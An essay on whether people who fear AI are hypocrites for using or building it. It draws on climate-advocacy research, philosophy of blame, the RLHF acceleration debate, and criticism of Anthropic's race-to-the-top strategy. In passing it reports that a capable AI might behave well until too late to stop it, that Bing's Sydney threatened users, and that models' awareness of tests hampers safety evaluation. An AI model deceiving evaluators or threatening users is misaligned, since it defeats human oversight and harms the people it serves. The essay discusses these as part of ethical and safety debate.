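
The leader's conduct affected participants' opinion of the leader much more than their own willingness to act. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated how much the leader cared about climate change at 2.20 if the leader had changed their own behavior and −0.09 if not. Participants' willingness to act averaged 1.35 and 1.14, respectively. Leaders who had changed made participants no more willing to act than the report without a leader did, while leaders who hadn't changed made them less willing.

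Participants didn't think the leader who hadn't changed their behaviour was exaggerating the problem any more than the leader who had. Westlake and colleagues also found no significant effect on people's wider perceptions of climate change, though the leader's conduct seems to have affected their views of the leader a good deal.

In the same survey, 90% agreed that the people with the biggest carbon footprints should make the biggest changes. This principle differs from DanielW's because it sets the bar by how much someone contributes to a risk rather than how much they fear it. Under it, an AI executive who expects no catastrophe would face a higher bar than a frightened student with one subscription.

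CAST's *Leading by example with low-carbon behaviours* (2024), a briefing from a British climate research centre, describes interviews with 19 members of Parliament. Some deliberately live sustainably to stay credible, but tend to keep quiet about it because they fear seeming too virtuous to the press, their rivals and their constituents. The briefing also covers a survey in which people who had given up flying for a year said that leaders had influenced them more than friends or family had. Since those people had all changed their behaviour, the survey can't show how often a leader's example has no effect.

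#### The penalty for preaching

In *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (2025), Niella, Navajas and Deroy compared people who do the same harm and differ only in whether they preach. In one story, Sofia urges her coworkers to cycle to help the environment, then drives every day that month. In the other version, she drives every day but doesn't lecture anyone. Across two American studies with 962 participants, people judged the same harm more severely if the person preached. In the second study, of politicians, the conduct's average acceptability rating fell from 3.49 to 2.83 when the politician preached.

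This penalty was smaller among people who supported climate policies, and smaller when the politician was on the participant's own side. Participants also divided an imaginary $100 between charities, knowing that the researchers would donate real money according to one person's choice. Reading about hypocrisy made no significant difference to how much they gave to the environment. The accusation therefore hurt the politician more than the cause, and mostly among already doubtful people. That may still matter to critics of AI, since a law restricting it may depend on doubtful people's votes.

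Results like these can shrink in larger studies. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited ways of talking about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points. None of the experiments on advocates' conduct followed people long enough to see whether they later used less energy or voted differently. Attari and colleagues add that American legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion, so even a lasting change in opinion might not produce a law.

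### Whether worried people act on their worries

Climate researchers know more than most people about the damage that flying does. *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,408 academics in which those who worked on climate change flew about five times a year and the others about four. But the climate researchers were also more likely to have taken steps to reduce or offset their flying. Their concern seems to have influenced them, though less than working in a career that rewards going to conferences.

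In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) looked for a similar gap among philosophers. They found that 60% of ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

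Both studies rely on self-reports, and people may describe their own behavior too favorably. Even so, the studies make DanielW's observation less surprising. If many ethicists eat meat they think it is wrong to eat, it isn't strange that some people who fear AI use it, particularly when their friends and employers do too.

Outsiders also misjudge other people's conduct. After the 2016 study, the climate contrarian Anthony Watts published what he said were aerial photographs of six climate scientists' homes, and called the scientists hypocrites because none of the houses had solar panels on the roof. Three replied that they had panels that the pictures didn't show. Another, Michael Mann, paid extra for electricity from wind power, according to Inside Climate News. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge how much someone uses AI, or why.

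### Four different accusations

If a campaigner warns that AI may kill everyone but also pays for a chatbot, a critic might accuse her of any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

The critic may mean that her conduct doesn't fit her beliefs. To show this *inconsistency*, the critic needs to know how much harm she thinks her subscription does and how much good she thinks she does with it. If she thinks it adds almost nothing to the danger and saves her five hours a week, her conduct fits her beliefs, however high her p(doom).

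Or the critic may mean that she knows she ought to cancel and doesn't. This is *weakness of will*, and many of the ethicists Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed may have shown it when they ate meat despite judging it wrong. A weak-willed person can be sincere. Her failure is even some evidence that she is, because someone who made up a moral rule for show could have picked one that was easier to keep.

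*Insincerity* means that she doesn't believe her own warning. In Vaidyanathan and Patterson's *It isn't easy being green* (2016), James Taylor, who ran a policy group called the Spark of Freedom Foundation, accused climate advocates of this. He compared flying film stars around the world for the climate to an animal rights group "hosting manatee barbecues to raise awareness about endangered species", and concluded that many advocates don't think a crisis is imminent. His example closely resembles DanielW's steak contest, but DanielW was mostly complaining about the contest's effects, while Taylor was making a claim about what advocates believe. An insincere person can also behave impeccably, as when a lobbyist cancels every subscription to make a paid campaign look heartfelt.

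People use *hypocrisy* for all three of these, but philosophers who write about blame usually mean something narrower. To them, a hypocrite blames other people for breaking a rule but excuses herself for breaking the same rule, without a good reason for the difference. If the campaigner tells a friend that it is shameful to pay for a chatbot but feels no shame about paying for one herself, she is a hypocrite. If she is equally ashamed of herself, she is weak-willed but not a hypocrite. If she blames nobody for using chatbots, it is hard to see how using one could make her a hypocrite.

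### Losing the right to blame

People blamed by a hypocrite often answer, "Who are you to talk?" They are denying that the hypocrite has *standing to blame*, the moral authority to criticise others for a wrong, without denying that they did wrong themselves.

R. Jay Wallace (2010) defends the reply in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons*. Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. In Wallace's view, people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites don't do this, so they protect themselves from the disapproval they inflict on others. They treat their own interests as more important than other people's, which conflicts with the idea that everyone has equal moral standing.

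Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, explain why hypocrites actually lose a right, and don't merely behave badly. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others for breaking a rule, but not to blame herself, and nothing justifies the difference.
2. In being so disposed, she rejects the idea that the rule applies equally to everyone.
3. The right to blame others for breaking a rule depends on people's equality under it.
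4. She therefore gives up her right to blame others for breaking that rule.

She loses it only for the rule she applies unfairly. The campaigner who is a hypocrite about chatbots can still blame a burglar.

One difficulty is that people can also apply a rule too harshly to themselves. Someone who torments herself over every message she sends to a chatbot, but readily forgives her friends for much worse, also treats herself and others unequally. Yet few people would say that she has lost the right to criticise a friend who goes too far. If so, unequal treatment can't be the whole explanation. Wallace's account handles her case more easily, because she isn't protecting herself at anyone else's expense.

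It is also unclear why someone who rejects equality should lose a right that rests on it. A politician who wants to ban other people's newspapers rejects equal freedom of speech, but most of us think he keeps his own. Fritz and Miller need to explain why blame is different. Perhaps the difference is that a blamer asks the person blamed to accept his authority, and the politician doesn't ask for that when he speaks.

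Macalester Bell (2013), in *The Standing to Blame*, argues that hypocrisy doesn't remove a person's standing to blame. Blame does more than express the blamer's authority. It can make wrongdoers see what they have done or encourage other people to uphold a standard, and a hypocrite's blame can still do both. We can criticise her hypocrisy without denying her right to speak. On this view, an AI executive whom the campaigner accuses of recklessness can point out that she has a fault too, but he can't dismiss the charge by pointing to her subscription.

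But even if Wallace, Fritz and Miller are right, their argument is about blame, and neither a warning nor a proposal for a law is blame. A smoker needs no special authority to say that cigarettes cause cancer, or to vote for a ban on advertising them. DanielW's worry about an activist's message therefore has to rest on evidence about how audiences react, because the loss of standing to blame doesn't support it.

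### What conduct can tell us about a warning

AI is equally dangerous whether or not the campaigner cancels her subscription. Attari makes the same point about overweight doctors who give diet advice. She would take their advice if their argument was sound, because she doesn't know what constraints they face.

Still, most people can't check every argument about AI and have to decide whom to trust. What a person does can be evidence of what that person believes, and how strong the evidence is depends on how much more often insincere people do the same thing. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that the campaigner believes her warning. If 60% of sincere campaigners pay for a chatbot, and 80% of insincere ones do, then learning that she pays for one should reduce the listener's confidence to

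(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 75%.

Running a public contest might be more revealing. If 1% of sincere campaigners would do it and 4% of insincere ones would, the listener's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 50%.

These percentages are invented, but the studies of flying and meat suggest that the first case is realistic. When many sincere people fail to act on their beliefs, one person's failure to do so is only weak evidence that they are insincere.

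Taylor's inference works much better for some dangers than for others. An engineer who says a bridge may collapse, and then drives her children over it every morning, probably doesn't believe what she says. If she did, she could keep them safe by taking another road. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't protect their children by cancelling an AI subscription, and a climate scientist can't make the summer cooler by staying at home. When a risk comes from many people's combined actions, those who believe in it have almost no selfish reason to stop contributing, so their failure to stop is only weak evidence that they don't believe in it.

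If the listener concludes that the campaigner is insincere, they have a reason to disregard her word, which puts them back where they were before she spoke. Her insincerity isn't a reason to think AI is safe, unless she has private information that it is. It also doesn't affect arguments the listener can check without trusting her. Westlake and colleagues' participants seem to have reasoned this way. They judged that a leader didn't care much about climate change, but they didn't think the leader was exaggerating.

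### A campaigner who drafts leaflets with a chatbot

Suppose the campaigner wants a law that would stop every company from training more powerful AI, and uses a chatbot to draft her leaflets. She wants the law to bind everyone, and would obey it herself. People who vote for higher taxes aren't hypocrites for paying only what they owe under current law, because they want a system in which everybody pays. Her law also wouldn't forbid the chatbot she is using, since a company has already trained it. The money she pays may help to train the next one, which is a real objection to subscribing but doesn't make her a hypocrite.

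Climate scientists have defended themselves in a similar way. Mann said he had never told anyone to stop travelling and that his wind power and hybrid car were irrelevant, because governments needed to put a price on carbon. Ken Caldeira told Vaidyanathan and Patterson that people will still want toast, so the solution is to power the toaster with wind or solar. He flew a lot, and called the offsets his department bought "mostly feel-good bullshit". Both men objected to emphasizing individual restraint, and some of their colleagues disliked the 2016 study because the scientist in it told people how to live.

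That objection matters for the campaigner. In the experiments by Attari, Sparkman and Westlake, the advocate always recommended changes in personal behaviour, sometimes alongside a policy, so the results don't show how an audience would treat someone who asks only for a law. She might lose less credibility than the scientist with the high energy bill, because she isn't ignoring her own advice. Or voters might not notice the difference and decide that she can't be very worried.

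She can at least work out how much credibility she can afford to lose. Suppose the chatbot saves enough time for her to distribute 20% more leaflets. If there is a probability q that voters find out, and each leaflet then loses a fraction d of its effect, using the chatbot helps the campaign as long as

1.2 × (1 − q × d) > 1,

which means that q × d must be below one sixth. If voters are as likely as not to find out, she can afford to lose up to a third of each leaflet's effect. Someone better known would have to assume that they will find out, and could afford to lose only a sixth.

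The campaigner might lose less credibility if she is open about using the chatbot. Attari advises climate advocates to do what they can and talk about it, which at least leaves less for an opponent to expose. But in Sparkman and Attari's experiment, the wasteful Branner described her own habits and still lost credibility, so candour alone may not be enough. The campaigner would also have to explain why she uses the chatbot, and "it lets me reach more voters" is a better explanation than "everyone else does".

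Her position is worse if she tells readers in the leaflet to cancel their subscriptions, because she is then ignoring her own advice, like the scientist who recommends saving energy but has a large house with a high energy bill. If she also calls people who keep their subscriptions selfish, she needs a reason why she isn't selfish too. She may have one if she uses the chatbot only for the campaign, but a reader who uses it to care for a sick parent also has a reason. She would do better to drop the insult or find a volunteer to do the writing.

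## Warning about AI, making it safer and building it

The campaigner's leaflets reach a few thousand voters at most, but other warnings about AI have reached people with money and ambition, and may have brought the danger closer. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building it, had helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, one of the people most afraid of AI sped it up a great deal just by explaining why he was afraid.

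### Warnings that recruited builders

Much of the record fits Altman's account. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, spoke that year at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. They met Peter Thiel through it, and he became one of their first investors. Legg already shared the fear of AI, and told LessWrong in 2011 that it was his number one risk for the century. Altman and Elon Musk had publicly called AI a threat to humanity before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. They did so partly because they didn't want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build AGI first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, had learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky's essays.

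Warnings about AI can encourage people to build it, because anyone who says that a machine might take over the world also implies that someone can build a machine that powerful. Some listeners believed this but dismissed the danger. Others took the danger seriously and wanted to build the machine before someone less careful did, much as Joseph Rotblat started work on a British atomic bomb because he feared a German one.

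It is harder to show that AI arrived sooner as a result. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed how well neural networks could recognise pictures, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid for their new company. Of these bidders, only DeepMind owed anything to Yudkowsky. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was invented by ordinary researchers working on language at Google. But Alec Radford, who used it to build the first GPT models, worked at OpenAI, and Google was slower to try very large versions. Without OpenAI, the industry might have taken anywhere from a few more months to several more years to see what such models could do. Altman was also needling a critic, and his remark implies that Yudkowsky is partly responsible for OpenAI, which Altman runs.

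The same warnings recruited many of the people who now try to make AI safe. To judge the warnings fairly, we would have to compare the present industry, whose founders had at least heard the argument, with one that started later under founders who hadn't. A higher p(doom) makes both the acceleration and the precautions matter more, so it isn't a reason for a frightened person to keep quiet. The audience matters more in deciding whether to speak. Telling rich technologists in 2010 that AGI was possible gave some of them an idea they might not otherwise have acted on. A warning to voters in 2026 has much less of that effect, because every large investor has already heard that AGI is possible.

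Some people suspect that companies still use warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, denied this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tend to soften their language for the press, but that he heard them express fear in private. His testimony is good evidence that the fear is real, but a sincere warning can still attract investors.

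Warnings might also do harm by ending up in the text that models learn from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues, in its subtitle's words, that "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". Hyperstition AI's novels about helpful machines are based on the same idea. The paper found that adding artificial documents to the training text improved models' behaviour with only a marginal effect on their general abilities. If that works for the largest models, AI companies can correct for gloomy essays without making their models much less capable, and the people who write those essays have little reason to stop.

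### Safety research that improved the product

A safety researcher can contribute to AI much more directly. The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, who feared that AI might escape human control, helped to develop the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

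Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected it to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what a very capable system does, and such a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But he thought researchers couldn't make much progress on those problems before they had built the simple version. More ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. And few outsiders would be interested in research on how RLHF might fail if nobody had tried it.

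In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and by January about 100 million people were using it. Critics concluded that research meant to make AI safe had made it profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't very important to AI companies' income at the time. He said developers could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good dialogues, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought ChatGPT had surprised people mainly because it was free, easy to use and much better than the last model they had heard of.

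His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and he credited most of that to RLHF. Christiano balked at the number until he learned that Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. He then said he would probably agree. Christiano's own estimates of the acceleration were as follows.

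| Cause | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days |
| 2–5% more investment for one year | Less than a week |
| 2–5% more investment in total | One to two weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |

Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other spending on AI, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, an effect of one to two weeks becomes three to ten weeks. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer.

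A week is short compared with the decades that AI took to develop, but it is a large effect for one person to help cause. At DanielW's p(doom) of one in eight, bringing the catastrophe forward by a week takes a week from each of a billion expected victims, or about 19 million years of life. If people have 40 years left on average, a 1 in 17,000 reduction in the chance of extinction would save about as much:

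8,000,000,000 × 40 / 17,000 ≈ 19,000,000.

RLHF must reduce the risk by that much to offset AI arriving a week sooner, leaving aside any harm or benefit from getting AI sooner if it goes well. This isn't demanding for a method the whole industry uses, provided it helps with the systems that could kill everyone.

The sum also leaves out a lost week of safety research. Christiano thought this loss was minor because so few people were working on safety in 2018. If ChatGPT came out a week early and later progress kept its pace, the world lost one week when few people were working on safety. If the release made companies race, the world is also losing time now, when thousands of people could use it for safety research. So the small chance Habryka gives to a fiercer race may matter more than the $10 billion.

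#### The evidence from Sydney

Three months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence against Christiano. He argued that if Sydney was the best that developers could do with other methods, a chatbot needed RLHF to make money.

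But a single failure under another company's management can't settle this, especially since the example relies on a guess about how that company trained the model. A better test would compare two OpenAI models from 2022, one that learned from answers people had rated highly and one that went through RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Other commenters warned that the two models might have started from different data, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

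One reader objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he is to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that the main effect of nearly all science is to make things happen sooner. He was right that we still have to weigh the harm of having commercial chatbots earlier against the benefit of having more years to study how RLHF fails. Both are smaller if others would have developed RLHF soon anyway, but not necessarily by the same amount.

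#### What researchers have said since

Later writers agree with Habryka that RLHF is commercially important. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a standard method that companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophe, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. It also notes that RLHF doesn't extend to sufficiently superhuman AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of the current era, used by all the leading companies, but adds that others can remove a model's safety training fairly easily.

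RLHF's popularity also supports Christiano's claim that somebody would have developed it, because any company that wanted polite chatbots had a motive, but it doesn't show how long that would have taken. Companies adopted RLHF quickly because it made their products better. Researchers call whatever developers give up to make a system safe the *alignment tax*, and for RLHF it was negative. A method that makes models safer but less useful may go unused, so anyone who refuses to work on methods that also improve the product will mostly produce ones that companies ignore.

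Most safety researchers seem to accept this. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred researchers with grants to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. About 70% disagreed that they should avoid research with some chance of also making AI more capable. These people chose the field and live on its grants, so their answers are weak evidence about whether they are right. Christiano himself rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on safety. He thought each project needed an argument that it dealt with an important failure.

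### Joining a company one fears

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith explained why he was joining a company that he thought might help destroy humanity. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years studying the risks of AI for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. At Anthropic he would help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave.

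He takes the danger about as seriously as DanielW could want. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology will destroy "the entire future of the human species", and sees a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that none should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't believe that cures and economic growth justify the risk. He thinks the only good reason to build superintelligence is that somebody else otherwise will, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company try.

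Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading AI company can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models, showing the public their alarming behaviour and telling governments from experience that they should regulate the industry. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he recognises that this thought experiment might mislead, because some of Anthropic's staff might otherwise be doing valuable safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on it doing good things that would cripple it commercially.

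Even if Anthropic does more harm than good, Carlsmith doesn't think it follows that he should stay away. In a footnote he says that a new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. This is close to DanielW's presumption, and Carlsmith treats it the same way DanielW's opponent did, as a default that the details of a job can outweigh. Suppose a company raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a new employee makes it one five-thousandth more effective. That adds

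0.01 / 5,000 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. If the employee's safety work lowers the chance by three in a million, the job does good inside a harmful company. But two in a million of eight billion lives is 16,000 expected deaths, so a person shouldn't take the job on a hunch.

#### Objections to taking the job

Carlsmith raises most of the obvious objections himself. The most damaging to his own role is that a document describing good behaviour may not help, because an AI that kills everyone would probably be one that disobeys its instructions, however good they are. He gives this objection some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying.

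He also considers whether people can do more to restrain AI companies from outside. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but thinks a pause only gives time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He also thinks insiders can help bring about a pause. He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the best safety researchers, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet". To protect his freedom to speak, he arranged to need the company's approval only for writing about his work there. He wrote the essay partly to keep people from taking his new job as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does.

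Money is the hardest of these to deal with. A reader objected that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to take shares in the company for the time being. He said he might donate some of the money, but that he also cared about his own security and freedom and about his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought shares affected his judgement much less than his friends, his status and his wish not to upset people. That may be true, but those are additional sources of bias, and an employee can at least give up the shares.

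#### Taking part, whatever the expected value

Many people think some projects are so wrong that nobody may join them, even to make them less harmful. Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, has argued that people are accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that leaving out any one would hardly have changed the destruction, but he doesn't think that excuses the crews.

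This view supports DanielW's principle in a way that expected value doesn't, because it sets the highest bar for the people who judge the risk most serious. In the calculation above, the total risk doesn't matter once we know how much difference the employee makes. But if joining a project is wrong because of what the whole project does, the total risk matters directly. Someone who thinks a company has a one in four chance of killing everyone then has a strong objection to taking any job there, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million may regard it as an ordinary employer.

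Carlsmith mentions moral constraints of this kind but doesn't examine them in detail. He has a fairly strong intuition that people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies, including companies he thinks more harmful than Anthropic. If the intuition is reliable, he says, "the company is harmful" can't be a sufficient reason to stay away. The inference is fair, but people who believe in the constraint won't share the intuition, and he might think too well of his friends. He also considers whether a company should act as it would want all its rivals to act, which would mean stopping. He replies that some rivals intend to carry on whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for all of them.

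A ban on taking part also has drawbacks. Applied strictly, it would stop the researcher in the example from saving a net 8,000 expected lives, and it might leave the work to people who aren't worried. It also has to specify who counts as taking part. The crews over Dresden shared the aim of destroying the city, whereas Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence yet. A prison doctor who treats torture victims isn't a torturer, but one who keeps them alive so that the questioning can continue may be. A safety researcher could resemble either doctor, depending on whether the research gives the company reasons to stop or makes it easier for the company to continue.

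Two AI company employees answered this question by resigning in 2026. Coxon had been helping to make models more capable, so he couldn't easily say that his work offset the harm. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought both of his former employers cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Benton had a job more like Carlsmith's. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if their companies continue, but less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop.

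Benton moved to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, because he doubted that governments would act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. He didn't say that it was wrong to stay. His argument was about where he could do the most good, and Carlsmith could accept it without changing his mind about the ethics.

### Anthropic and its critics

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that the company is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 warning about extinction from AI, organised the statement.

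The signers include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, Rutger Bregman, Huw Price and R. Jay Wallace, all of whose arguments appeared earlier, also signed, as did Kutz. So did Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first work on training language models with RLHF. According to *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026), the director of the Center for AI Safety said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

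The signers can't all believe that Anthropic is building something too dangerous to build, since Verdon wants companies to build it. But an accelerationist can still complain that Anthropic doesn't act on its own beliefs, or that it uses fear to win customers and favourable laws. So the breadth of the coalition makes the charge of inconsistency look stronger than the charge of endangering everyone, though many of the signers would make both.

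#### Is it worse to admit the danger?

Anthropic's leading rivals have also acknowledged the risk. Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 warning, as did Dario Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The critics think Anthropic is unique in presenting itself as the safe company and profiting from that reputation.

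If two companies have seen the same evidence and build the same product, but only one admits that the product might kill everyone, that company is more like Anna at the dam, and we may reasonably blame it more. But the other company endangers people just as much and will probably take fewer precautions, so a regulator should treat the two alike.

Blaming the candid company more might also teach other companies to keep quiet, as Viscusi feared juries had taught car makers. But the car makers in his experiment only lost by examining the risk, whereas Anthropic's warnings have helped it attract staff and investors. Some extra criticism may only cancel out that advantage. Critics could avoid punishing honesty by criticizing the company for promises it didn't keep.

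*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), which Soares wrote under his forum name, takes roughly this approach. Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary. According to Soares, when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation. Soares thinks a company that excuses itself by pointing to the race should be the loudest in asking governments to end it.

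Amodei has made some requests of that kind. In June 2026 he called for binding rules like those for aircraft, with technical testing of the most advanced models, and in a September essay he called on the industry to pace its progress. But he was also selling AI models during this period, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the September essay.

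#### The race to the top

Amodei's main defence is what he calls the *race to the top*, in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He says this works much better if the company is at the frontier, because rivals and governments pay more attention to a leader. He wrote this in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies in the interest of AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply and summarises the argument.

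Calvin had listed nine things that didn't look like the conduct of a frightened company. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called four of the nine ordinary business and agreed the company could have handled three others better. He responded by listing actions that he said had lost the company money or political support. Anthropic had backed a Californian safety law, filtered out dangerous biological information so strictly that it lost business, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese companies and clashed with the Pentagon.

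Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. He says a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. Amodei's list is better evidence of sincerity than of safety, because an act can cost Anthropic a lot without doing much to lower the risk to everyone else. Calvin's list shows that Anthropic is trying to win, but it is weak evidence of insincerity because Amodei's strategy openly requires Anthropic to try.

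The remaining two items on Calvin's list are the most serious. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, a change Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous AI a little later, from people who care less about safety.

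But the race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic, and they can copy a weaker promise as well as a stronger one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's in 2023, which is some of the best evidence for Amodei's theory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the reverse, a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

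#### What would show that the bar had been met

Suppose that competition from Anthropic raises the risk of catastrophe by a fraction a, and that its example then leads the industry to remove a fraction x of the result. Anthropic lowers the risk overall if

(1 + a) × (1 − x) < 1,

which means that x must be greater than a/(1 + a). If the company makes a catastrophe 10% more likely, its example must remove about 9% of the resulting risk. If it makes one 50% more likely, the example must remove a third. As with the researcher who pays for a chatbot, p(doom) isn't in the formula.

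Evidence about x would show that Anthropic led its rivals to become safer sooner than they otherwise would have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how the companies compare. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports the scores.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
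| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the MisAnthropic Statement four months later. His signature is consistent with the index, because a C+ can be the highest grade even if no company is safe. OpenAI overtook Anthropic on risk assessment by testing for more dangers and working with more outside testers, which is what a race to the top should look like, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the same index. The index measures policies and published information, so it can't show that anyone's AI is less likely to kill people, or that Anthropic caused a rival to improve. Mistral also said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the method penalises companies that let customers choose their own safety controls.

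Evidence about a would show how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because Anthropic competes. This is probably harder to get, because each company says it is only keeping up with the others. In its share prospectus, Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier, and admits that models' awareness of tests limits its ability to tell whether they are safe. About 80 of the prospectus's 261 main pages describe risks, compared with 48 on the business. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are better evidence of the lawyers' caution than of the company's willingness to stop. Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, which is more informative but measures effort rather than results.

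In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer the company's strategy from its behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can still control, and then plans to pause and use its lead over rivals to do safety research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, so the pause would be too short to be much use. But a short lead also helps Anthropic's defenders a little, because rivals who are only weeks behind would reach the same point almost as soon without Anthropic, unless competition from Anthropic is what keeps them moving so fast.

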